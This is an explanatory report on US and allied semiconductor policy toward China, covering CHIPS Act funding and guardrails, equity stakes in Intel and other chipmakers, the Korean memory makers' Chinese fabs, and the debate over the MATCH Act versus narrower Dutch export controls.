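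**The scanner breaks down.** It is now in the 7 nm fab, and SMIC asks ASML to repair it. If the repair needs only labour and materials already in China, neither government has to approve it, even if one of ASML's engineers is American, because of the 2023 exemption for employees of allied companies. A specially designed part from the Netherlands needs a Dutch licence, as do technical documents from there that are necessary for the repair. A laser module from Cymer's American factory needs an American licence, which the bureau would probably refuse. ASML may restore the scanner to its old speed but needs a Dutch licence to send equipment that would make it at least 1% faster.

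In the same fab, an etching machine from Lam Research has also stopped. Lam needs a licence from the US government to send an engineer, a part or a software key. Without one, SMIC must repair the machine itself, find parts elsewhere or buy a Chinese replacement.

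## The CHIPS Act: what it pays for and what it forbids

The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022, pays companies to make chips in the United States, which then produced only about 10% of the world's commercial supply. It also limits what recipients may build in China. These limits, known as guardrails, apply even to investments that need no export licence.

### Grants, loans and a tax credit

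The Commerce Department runs the main fund through its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The fund holds $39 billion for grants, loans and loan guarantees, according to NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the regulation that contains the guardrails. Companies can use the money to build, expand or modernise American fabs, packaging plants, and factories that make chipmaking machines or materials. The Act lets Commerce spend up to $6 billion of the fund on the cost of lending, enough to support up to $75 billion in loans.

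When the Commerce Department opened the fund to applicants in February 2023, it wanted at least two new clusters of fabs for the most advanced processors, several large packaging plants, and DRAM production at competitive cost. It also wanted more of the older chips that cars, weapons and infrastructure need. A separate fund for research is worth $10 billion, according to The Standard's *US to award US$389 million in R&D funds for power semiconductors*.

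For many companies, the tax credit is worth more than the grants. govinfo's *Advanced manufacturing investment credit* gives the original rate as 25% of a company's investment in a qualifying plant. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax law of 2025, raised this to 35% for projects that enter service after 31 December 2025, according to BDO's *Section 48D Credit Opportunities for Semiconductor Manufacturing and Production Equipment Companies*. A company can take the credit as a cash payment, so it benefits even if it owes little tax.

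The Commerce Department chooses which companies get grants and negotiates the amounts, but any company that meets the legal tests can claim the tax credit, and the total claimed has no cap. TSMC's grant of up to $6.6 billion was about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to invest in Arizona. The tax credit now covers 35% of qualifying investment.

The credit does not cover property whose construction begins after 31 December 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §48D*, which reproduces the current tax code. A fab that breaks ground by then can still earn the credit years later, but one started after that date will get no credit unless Congress extends the deadline.

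### From application to payment

Under the Biden administration, companies applied for funding to NIST's CHIPS office, which examined each project's finances and value to national security. The two sides then signed nonbinding preliminary terms. After further checks, they negotiated a final contract, often for a smaller sum. Commerce offered Intel up to $8.5 billion in preliminary terms in March 2024 and signed a final contract for up to $7.865 billion that November.

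A final award sets the maximum Commerce will pay. Under Intel's contract, Commerce released money as the company reached milestones such as finishing a building or hitting a production target, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. Intel also had to follow workforce rules and give the government a share of each project's cash flow above a set threshold.

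The Trump administration has kept a similar sequence for research awards. Commerce signed a letter of intent with Atom Computing, a quantum computing company, in May 2026 and finalized an award of up to $100 million on 13 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Commerce Finalizes $100M CHIPS Award to Atom Computing* (2026). GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that makes older kinds of chip, can draw up to $375 million for quantum research over five years if it meets its milestones (GlobalFoundries, 2026).

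### The guardrails

For ten years from the date of its award, a recipient may not materially expand its chipmaking capacity in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The ban also covers companies in the recipient's corporate group, generally those linked by ownership of at least 80%. "Material expansion" means adding a cleanroom, a production line or other space that raises a fab's capacity by more than 5%. The September 2023 definition mentioned only existing fabs, which seemed to leave companies free to build new ones, so NIST added new fabs that December.

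The limits are looser for older chips, which the Act calls legacy semiconductors. Commerce defined these as processors of the 28 nm generation or older, DRAM with a half-pitch above 18 nm, and flash memory with fewer than 128 layers. It refused to count improved versions of 28 nm, because companies could have used them for the kind of expansion the Act was meant to stop. It also excluded some older chips with military uses, such as radiation-resistant chips.

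| Capacity added in a listed country through new space or lines | Advanced chips | Legacy chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | Yes | Yes |
| More than 5% but less than 10% | No | Yes |
| 10% or more, or a new fab | No | Only if at least 85% of the fab's output, by value, goes into products used in that country |

The 85% test depends on where people use the finished product. If a fab in China sells a chip to a Chinese phone maker that exports the phone to Europe, the chip does not count towards the 85%. Chipmakers objected that they sell through long chains of distributors and cannot follow each chip to its user. Commerce replied that chipmakers could develop ways to track them. It chose a high threshold because it feared that American money might indirectly help flood the world with cheap older chips and make American fabs unviable.

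Commerce measures a fab's capacity in wafers per year and counts only growth that comes from added space or lines. Its draft rule also counted growth from new equipment, but Commerce dropped that provision after companies explained that fabs replace machines all the time. A recipient may therefore refit a Chinese fab to make much more advanced chips if it adds no space or lines and can get the machines. For example, moving from 100 to 200 layers of memory lets each wafer hold far more data but does not increase the fab's measured capacity.

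Each company's agreement records the capacity of its fabs in China, and expansion is measured from that figure. For a fab still under construction, Commerce may record the planned capacity, in which case the fab can grow to that size without the growth counting as expansion. Some other terms are also negotiated project by project, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule From Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding*, so the public rule does not show exactly what each recipient promised.

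Another guardrail bars recipients from knowingly doing joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or licensing technology to one, in fields that raise national security concerns. Such entities include any company based in China, and any company elsewhere in which Chinese entities hold at least 25%. The fields include chips and related technology subject to export controls for security reasons, as well as others such as quantum chips and silicon photonics, which moves data with light. Export law applies only to items under American jurisdiction, but this ban also covers research that a recipient's foreign laboratory does with foreign technology. Commerce rejected a commenter's request to align the ban with export law, but it exempted patents, work on industry standards, customer support and projects already under way and recorded in the agreement.

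Before any significant expansion in a listed country, a recipient must notify the commerce secretary, even if it believes the project is allowed. The secretary has 90 days to make an initial decision, and the company has 14 days to contest it. If the final decision is no, the company must certify within 45 days that it has abandoned the project. If it goes ahead anyway, it owes the government its full award, with interest from the date of the final decision. The secretary can waive repayment in return for an agreement that reduces the security risk. A recipient that breaks the research ban can also lose its whole award.

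Commerce expected few breaches, reasoning that nobody can hide a new fab because fabs take years to build and the trade press follows them. That is persuasive for construction, but joint research is harder to detect, and the rule depends largely on companies' own records.

Companies that claim the tax credit face a similar ten-year restriction, but it runs from the date the plant enters service. A company that won a grant in 2024 and opens its fab in 2028 would be free of the grant's limit on expansion in 2034 and of the credit's in 2038.

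### The government becomes a shareholder

When the Biden administration left office in January 2025, Commerce had signed final awards for more than $33 billion of the $39 billion. Much of that money was still unpaid because companies had not reached their milestones. The Trump administration has since renegotiated some awards and taken shares in companies in return for funding.

Intel was the first large case. On 22 August 2025 it agreed to give the government up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, in exchange for $8.87 billion, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025). Commerce had already promised Intel all of this money. Intel received $5.695 billion at once, the remainder of its manufacturing award. It receives the other $3.175 billion as it does the work for Secure Enclave, a CHIPS Act programme to make chips for the military. Intel put 158.7 million of the shares in escrow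 and hands them over as those payments arrive.

The government cannot use the shares to run Intel, because it must usually vote as the board recommends. It also received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51% within five years. The warrants would make selling that business costly for Intel's other shareholders.

To release the money early, Commerce gave up most of its control over how Intel spends it. Intel reported that the amended contract removed the project milestones, cash-flow sharing and nearly all the workforce rules. Commerce can therefore no longer withhold payment if Intel is late with a fab in Arizona. The limits on joint research and on expansion in China stayed, and Commerce can still demand repayment if Intel expands there. Intel also cannot use the money for dividends or share buybacks.

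The bargain has paid off financially so far. The 433.3 million shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November, according to Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*. Both figures include the escrow shares. Intel released only about 24 million of these in the first nine months of 2026, which at $20 a share corresponds to roughly $480 million of Secure Enclave payments. If Intel does not earn the rest of the money, the government gets half of the remaining shares for nothing and Intel cancels the other half.

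Critics object both to the stake and to how Commerce obtained it. According to Kasanmascheff's account of a shareholder lawsuit, Intel's notes of a call record a Commerce lawyer warning the company's finance chief of unpredictable consequences if the board refused. The board learned of the demand two days before Intel signed. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that a judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) argues that a government with shares in one chipmaker puts its rivals at a disadvantage and invites corruption. Intel warned investors that a court or a later government might find the deal unauthorised, and that foreign governments might treat it differently. Intel earned 76% of its revenue abroad in 2024.

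Supporters can reply that the original grant would have given taxpayers no shares, and that Intel, short of cash, might have taken years to meet its milestones. But the government's profit comes from Intel's share price, which is weak evidence of whether the Act is producing more American chips.

The Commerce Department now routinely asks for shares in the companies it funds. In October 2026 it arranged to take about 4% of GlobalFoundries, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award*. It also redirected up to $955 million of the company's existing award of up to $1.5 billion towards silicon photonics, silicon-germanium chips and advanced packaging, without raising the total.

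Research money comes with the same condition. In August 2025 Commerce took back up to $7.4 billion that the previous administration had set aside for Natcast, a nonprofit created to run a national chip research centre. From May to October 2026 it signed letters of intent with individual companies for about $3.3 billion: $2.013 billion for quantum computing, then $874 million for fields such as photonics and AI memory, and $389 million for power chips and materials. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips* describes the stakes in the last group as non-voting. Final awards are following one at a time. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026) records one of $38 million to the quantum company Diraq in late November.

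### Tariffs and foreign money

The administration also uses tariffs to bring fabs to the United States. In August 2025 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imported chips and promised to spare companies that build in America. In January 2026 he imposed a much narrower tariff of 25% on certain advanced AI chips, with an exemption for chips bound for American data centres. Under a trade deal with Taiwan that month, a Taiwanese company building an American fab may import chips equal to two and a half times the fab's planned capacity free of such duties during construction. This relief works like a subsidy, but Congress does not have to appropriate money for it.

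Under its trade agreement with Washington, Japan will also provide up to $21 billion for two new GlobalFoundries fabs in Malta, New York, 14 times the company's original manufacturing award. GlobalFoundries expects the first fab to open in 2029 and each to process about 900,000 wafers a year. It planned to break ground on the first before the end of 2026, in time for the tax credit.

### What the subsidised fabs produce

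TSMC has moved fastest of the four largest recipients. It reported in January 2025 that its first Arizona fab had begun high-volume production of 4 nm chips in the previous quarter, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan. It plans to make 3 nm chips in a second fab from 2027. TSMC does not publish the site's monthly output, but in 2022 it planned for the two fabs together to process 600,000 wafers a year. That would be under 4% of its total annual capacity in 2024, which was roughly 17 million wafers.

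Intel is operating one new fab in Arizona, which makes chips on 18A, Intel's most advanced process and a rival to TSMC's 2 nm generation. It does not expect the next one to open until 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026). It has postponed its Ohio fabs to 2030 or later.

Samsung won up to $4.745 billion for its site in Taylor, Texas. It first planned to open the fab in 2024 and make 4 nm chips, but postponed the opening to 2026 and switched to 2 nm. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla, which gave the fab the large customer it had lacked. Micron, the American memory maker, won about $6.2 billion for DRAM fabs in Idaho and New York. As of December 2025, it expected the first wafers from Idaho in mid-2027, so the Act's aim of making advanced DRAM in large volumes at competitive cost is still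 some way off.

### Samsung and SK Hynix in China

The guardrails matter most to companies that already have large fabs in China. In 2023 Commerce estimated that the rule would affect fewer than ten firms. Two of them are the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel. Samsung's CHIPS award is for Texas, and SK Hynix's, worth up to $458 million, is for a packaging plant in Indiana. Both companies signed their award agreements in December 2024, so the limits on expansion apply to them until December 2034.

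All three Chinese sites make chips too advanced to count as legacy, so the companies may add no more than 5% to each site's capacity through new space or lines. The guardrails allow them to install better machines, but many of those machines are American, and the companies need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security to install them. To stack more layers, flash memory makers need very precise etching machines, such as Lam Research's, which cut deep, narrow holes through the stack.

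Until 31 December 2025, the bureau treated the Korean companies' Chinese subsidiaries as "validated end users", so suppliers could send them most American machines, parts and software without a licence. It had announced on 29 August that it would withdraw the status. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called the status a loophole that no American-owned fab in China enjoyed. The Federal Register (2025) lists the subsidiaries that lost it as Samsung China Semiconductor, SK hynix Semiconductor (China), which runs Wuxi, and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). A Taiwanese-owned fab also lost its permission, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

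The bureau said it would grant licences to keep the existing fabs running but not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. In practice, the two companies now apply every year. Reuters reported on 30 December 2025 that Washington had approved their shipments for 2026, according to headlines compiled by kdwalmsley in *(Video) Chips War update*.

The stated policy would freeze the fabs at their current level, but Samsung and SK Hynix are both upgrading them. Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant, which makes about 40% of its flash memory, from chips with about 200 layers to chips with 286, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, a 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources. It aims to process 5,000 wafers a month on the new line-up in December 2026 and 40,000 a month a year later. SK Hynix wants to move its Dalian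 plant from 192 layers to 240 or more. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported that both companies will spend more on equipment at their Chinese flash plants through 2027.

Samsung says it is following American rules and adding no capacity. That is a good defence under the guardrails, because Samsung is refitting lines in existing space. The upgrade is harder to justify under the licensing policy, because 286 layers is better technology than 200. Reuters could not establish which licences the companies hold, and the bureau only repeated its 2025 statement. One source said SK Hynix has permission to make chips with up to 240 layers in Dalian. If so, the bureau has already allowed more than it said it would in its announcement.

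The licences also affect investment in the United States. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, plans to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory fabs in Marcy, New York, but the limits on its Chinese plant threaten the project, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). The plant, in Dalian, is Solidigm's only source of chips. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues more broadly that Washington needs Korean companies to carry out its plans. Delay could also cost Solidigm the tax credit, which covers only construction that starts by the end of December and would be worth $15.75 billion if all $45 billion qualified. If Solidigm claimed it, the credit's own limit on expansion in China would apply for ten years after the New York fabs opened.

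Samsung and SK Hynix are losing market share in China to YMTC, the Chinese flash memory maker. YMTC took 38.5% of the Chinese market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28% for the whole of 2025, while Samsung fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix from 20% to 17%. Reuters attributes part of the decline to both Korean companies' trouble refitting their fabs. Their combined loss of 5.5 points accounts for only about half of YMTC's gain, so other suppliers must have lost share too. Reuters also reported in August 2026 that Samsung and SK Hynix had begun testing Chinese chipmaking machines in case Washington cuts off the American ones.

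## The case for one set of strict controls across the allies

Lam Research needs an American licence to repair an etching machine in one of SMIC's advanced fabs, while ASML can often repair a scanner in the same building without one. A bipartisan group in Congress wants the United States and its allies to apply the same strict controls to all of China, and has proposed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026, and Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim introduced a Senate version on 13 April. Much of the group's evidence comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which spent 11 months collecting sales data from ASML, Applied Materials, Lam, KLA and Tokyo Electron.

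The argument has five parts:

1. China's armed forces want advanced chips for AI.
2. China cannot make those chips without foreign machines, and cannot yet build the most important machines itself.
3. Under the present rules, the machines still reach the companies that Washington is trying to stop.
4. American toolmakers lose business to allied ones, so the United States pays for controls that do not work.
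5. The allies should therefore match American controls, and Washington should impose its own rules on those that refuse.

### Chips for the Chinese military

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) plans for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, in which forces use AI and other heavy computing to find targets and make decisions. The House Select Committee on the CCP counts nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related contract awards by the PLA in 2023 and 2024. Companies outside the traditional defence industry won most of those contracts. If ordinary technology companies supply the military, a list of known military companies will miss many suppliers, and any advanced chip made in China could end up in military use. This is the committee's main reason for wanting countrywide controls.

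The contracts are good evidence that the PLA wants AI and is buying it, but weaker evidence that a chip shortage would hold it back, because a government can give its military priority when chips are scarce. The committee also expects older chips to remain ubiquitous in weapons, since they can be sturdier and cheaper. It concludes that controls should cover machines for older chips too, and recommends restricting every machine that can process 300 mm wafers, which goes well beyond the MATCH Act.

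A stronger version of the argument is that China's total computing power matters more than which customer gets a particular chip. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that endorsed the bill, argues that controls on chipmaking tools have been critical to the American lead in computing power, and that this lead underpins American AI. The committee cites a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, though another estimate put production of its main model at 800,000. American companies were expected to install more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year, many of them two to four times as powerful as Huawei's.

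The committee also worries that the United States and its allies will lose leverage over China. They can threaten to cut off its supply of chips and chipmaking machines only while it needs them. If China builds a complete industry of its own, the threat will no longer deter it in a crisis.

### What China buys because it cannot build it

Chinese fabs spent $38 billion on the five toolmakers' products and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who endorses the MATCH Act, says chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP takes these purchases as proof that China depends on foreign machines, since Beijing has wanted to replace them for years. A 2015 government roadmap called for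 Chinese-made immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030. In October 2025 the committee found that no Chinese company had produced a commercially viable machine of either kind.

Opponents say a ban would speed up China's own toolmaking. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made this point in October 2026. The committee replies that Beijing is already trying as hard as it can. It puts the three rounds of China's main state chip fund at about $100 billion and suggests that Chinese toolmakers may be unable to absorb more funding.

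That answers the concern about money better than the one about customers. A Chinese fab that can buy a proven foreign machine has a commercial reason to avoid an untested Chinese one, and a ban would remove that reason. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

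### How machines get past the present rules

Entity controls work only on companies that Washington has already identified. The committee counts a company as restricted if it is on the Entity List or on one of two other American lists of companies linked to the Chinese military. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies that were restricted at the time of sale fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The whole increase must therefore have come from companies that Washington had not yet listed when Lam sold to them.

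Washington did not list SwaySure and Pengxinxu, two chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei, until December 2024. Both belong to the Shenzhen city government, which also owns the toolmaker SiCarrier. The figures show that listing companies one by one can move purchases from one buyer to another without reducing the total, though they do not show whether Lam knew where its new customers' chips would go. The committee does not allege that Lam broke any law.

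Countrywide controls have had a clearer effect. Chinese orders for two of ASML's best immersion scanners, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero after the Dutch restricted them. Over the same period, Chinese orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled, because only a few advanced fabs then needed a licence to receive one. China's share of ASML's immersion scanner sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. By one estimate in the Hindustan Times, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

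Buyers said the older scanners were for ordinary chips, but SMIC can use the same machines to make 7 nm processors. This is the best evidence for controlling scanners by type across all of China. The Dutch licence requirement of September 2024 has since closed part of this gap.

US controls had gaps too. When Washington put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, it said it would refuse only machines uniquely needed for chips at 10 nm and below, and would judge other applications case by case. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that one toolmaker then filed 196 applications to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates by the end of 2024. Commerce approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or were returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved machines were very likely not the most advanced. Still, the approvals weaken any claim that allied governments are the main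 source of the problem, and they help explain why the sponsors want Congress to write the licensing policy into law.

### The level playing field

In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were restricted at the time, 56% less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, and the two companies' combined sales to such buyers had more than tripled since 2022. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation concludes that the controls have hurt the United States economically and politically while foreign suppliers took the business.

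The sponsors call this backfilling, and it matters for security as well as profits. If a Chinese fab can replace a forbidden American machine with a Japanese one, Lam loses a sale and the control barely hinders the fab.

These figures exaggerate the problem. ASML's main products have no American competitors, so most of its $2.98 billion did not come at an American company's expense. Tokyo Electron competes directly with all three American firms, so its smaller total is the better measure of lost business. The gap also nearly disappears when the committee counts sales to every company that was restricted by February 2025, including sales made before Washington listed it. On that measure, two of the American toolmakers earned 20% of their worldwide revenue from these companies in 2024, and ASML and Tokyo Electron together earned 19%. American firms were selling to much the same buyers, but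 mostly before Washington listed those buyers. This strengthens the evidence that the controls leaked, but weakens the evidence that they were unfair to American firms.

The committee also expects the industry to recover from losing the Chinese market. It quotes ASML's former chief executive Peter Wennink, who thought if China were shut out, chipmakers would build the fabs elsewhere after perhaps a "temporary hiccup". KLA's chief executive made a similar prediction about customers who chose not to invest in China.

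### Why the sponsors want a law

Washington could already do much of this without Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security could extend the foreign direct product rule to Dutch and Japanese machines by ending the two countries' exemption. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Amuse on X, argues that Congress should leave that choice to the president, who can then trade a softer rule for something else. It cites the suspension of the Affiliates Rule under the 2025 trade truce with China as an example of useful flexibility.

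Supporters of the bill can draw the opposite lesson from the same suspension. Copying an American control loses the Netherlands export revenue and angers Beijing, so a Dutch minister has little reason to do it if Washington may drop the control in its next trade deal. Senator Kim argues that legislation would show the world that American export controls are "enduring".

The endorsements differ in tone about the allies. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET supports working with allies first and imposing American rules second, and the Senate bill calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, wants to hold allies' "feet to the fire". Someone could accept that the present rules have gaps and still doubt that a deadline will persuade the Dutch or Japanese governments. The last step of the argument therefore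 depends on how allied governments respond to pressure, which the committee's sales data don't measure.

### How the MATCH Act would work

The Act has three public texts: the original House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026), the Senate bill (U.S. Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026), and a rewrite of the House bill that Baumgartner offered in committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). All three follow the same sequence.

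Under the bills, the Commerce and State departments would list chokepoint machines and parts, working with the Defense and Energy departments in the House versions. A machine belongs on the list if no "country of concern", such as China or Russia, makes a comparable one in large numbers. The Senate bill counts Chinese output as large only if it could meet 75% of demand from all the countries of concern, and a Chinese machine as comparable only if an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would be as satisfied with it as with the market leader's. By this definition many etching machines would count as chokepoints, although China already makes some of its own.

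The departments also list factories, including Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips, fabs belonging to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and the premises of every Chinese toolmaker. For a listed factory, the controls cover almost any product, because the bill applies to any foreign item that contains a chip made with American technology. Listing the toolmakers is meant to cut off the foreign parts they need to build Chinese replacements.

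Washington asks each supplier country to refuse listed machines to the whole of China, refuse other equipment to listed factories, and require licences for servicing there. The allies have 150 days from the Act's passage to do this under the Senate bill and 240 under the House substitute. They may adopt equivalent policies that have "the same practical effect". The present Dutch regulation would fail this test because it has no presumption of denial and does not control repair work as such.

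At the deadline, the departments tell Congress which allies have adopted the controls. The Senate bill also requires them to certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm national security. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days under the Senate bill or 60 under the substitute, if an ally is taking concrete steps and they have acted to prevent Chinese stockpiling.

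If an ally has not matched American controls, Commerce must extend them to listed machines exported from that country, bar its suppliers from sending equipment to listed factories, and require an American licence for servicing there. The House substitute suggests that Commerce could claim authority over the machines directly, remove allied countries' current exemptions, or forbid the use of essential American parts in machines bound for China. It also suggests relying on an existing rule against servicing goods exported in breach of American law.

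Commerce may end these controls once the ally has adopted equivalent ones. If the ally later weakens them, the United States must restore its own within 60 days. The substitute also counts lenient licensing decisions as weakening, so a strict list with generous exceptions would not be enough.

The change would be large for the NXT:1980i in SMIC's 7 nm fab. If the Netherlands did not adopt matching controls, ASML would need an American licence even to repair the machine using only labour and materials already in China.

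Foreign companies' existing fabs in China are exempt from the Act's countrywide controls as long as a company based outside the countries of concern owns and operates them. Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's plants in Wuxi and Dalian would qualify, though they would still need the yearly American licences they need now. New fabs and existing plants sold to Chinese buyers would not qualify.

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
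|---|---|---|---|
| Time to list machines and fabs | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | up to 90 days | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Immersion scanners | all | all | apparently all |
| Cryogenic etching machines | named | named | not named |
| Huawei and Hua Hong fabs | all | all | only if they make advanced chips |
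| New machines for China | policy of denial | policy of denial | presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing | policy of denial | policy of denial | no stated policy |
| Expiry | after five years | none | after five years |

The substitute covers immersion scanners by citing an entry in the American control list, but it appears to drop that entry's overlay limit. If so, it would cover even the oldest immersion machines, which no government now controls by type.

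### What Congress softened, and where the bill stands

The biggest concession to toolmakers in the spring was on cryogenic etching, which cuts the holes in flash memory at very low temperatures. The original House bill named cryogenic etching machines, tools that deposit cobalt and tools that make vertical connections through a chip. The substitute named none of them, although the yearly review could add them back. The substitute also gave allies three more months and replaced outright denial of licences with a presumption of denial. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 36 to 8 in April, according to Amuse on X.

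*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July lawmakers moved to attach the Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. A Senate amendment contained the stricter version, with its 150-day deadline. On 12 November the chairmen of three House committees, including John Moolenaar of the Select Committee, urged Congress to pass the Act as part of the defence bill. When Politico asked Ricketts whether he would change the bill to protect European industry, he refused, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*.

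In early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved including the Act in the final defence bill. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the negotiators needed and that they had made few changes to the three bills. One change helps ASML and other toolmakers by letting them service restricted machines in China with American permission. Earlier wording would have banned the work outright. The Dutch government rejected this compromise, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*.

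The servicing concession looks less new beside the April texts. The House substitute already required a licence for servicing but did not tell Commerce to refuse it, so the negotiators may have chosen the House's approach over the Senate's. They may have done the same with the deadline, since the Hindustan Times reported in December that allies would have eight months, or about 240 days. How much servicing would continue depends on how Commerce judges the applications, and the substitute is unclear about this. It requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports or merely equal treatment of American and allied companies.

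Congress had not passed the defence bill by 5 December, and senators were still seeking changes to unrelated parts of it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act has a good chance of passing. The Act's deadline, expiry date and list of machines will remain uncertain until the negotiators release the final text.

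### What success would look like

Moolenaar has set the most concrete goal. In the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), he promises that the next decade of growth in chip manufacturing will happen in the United States and allied countries, "not China". One test is where toolmakers sell their machines. China provided 39% of the five companies' revenue in 2024, but its share was falling before Congress acted. ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall from 29.1% in 2025 to about 20% in 2026, according to Zhang. A further fall would count in the Act's favour only if it were faster than the existing trend. The House texts would expire after five years, halfway through Moolenaar's decade.

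Ricketts wants to stop Chinese companies from using front companies to get round the controls, and to end the disadvantage of American toolmakers. The committee's sales figures provide a baseline for measuring progress on both aims. If he succeeds, sales to newly created or unlisted chipmakers should fall, and the gap between American and allied sales to restricted companies should narrow. The gap could also narrow if Washington granted American companies more licences, which would be fairer to Lam but would defeat the purpose of the controls.

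Kim's aim is harder to meet, because Kim wants both to keep advanced machines out of China and to prevent China from gaining the means to make advanced chips itself. The House Select Committee on the CCP put Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market in 2023 at 14%. If that share climbs faster after the Act, particularly in lithography, the controls will have achieved the first aim but undermined the second. Chinese output of AI chips should also stay far below American output, the result that matters most to the argument about military AI.

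The April texts would require officials to report to Congress each year on the machines, the factories and the state of allied controls, but not to measure any of these results, including how many advanced chips China makes.

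## The case for narrow controls decided by each country

The Dutch government, the European Commission and ASML accept much of the American argument. The Netherlands has never let an EUV scanner go to China, and its foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, says the cabinet shares its partners' worries about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. All three disagree with the MATCH Act's sponsors about how many machines the controls should cover and which government should decide. These are separate questions, since a Dutch minister could want very wide controls and still insist that Dutch law impose them.

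### Judging each sale

*Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Dutch position. In it, the minister, Sjoerdsma, answers written questions from Hoogeveen, a member of parliament for the right-wing party JA21. Sjoerdsma calls the Dutch approach "surgical", meaning that officials start from a particular national security risk and try to prevent unwanted end use. Sjoerdsma adds that the controls are country-neutral under EU law, that officials judge each application on its merits, and that an export control is not an export ban.

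A government might want to review exports of immersion scanners case by case because fabs use the same model to make AI processors and the chips in washing machines. A countrywide ban blocks sales to both kinds of buyer, so much of its economic cost comes from stopping sales that pose little military risk. An official who looks at the buyer and the stated use can refuse one sale and approve the other.

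The Dutch controls do not single out China. This is partly a courtesy to Beijing, but it also makes the controls harder to evade. ASML needs a licence to ship a listed scanner anywhere outside the EU, so a Chinese buyer cannot avoid the requirement by ordering through a company in Malaysia. A control aimed at China alone depends on the seller knowing where the machine will end up.

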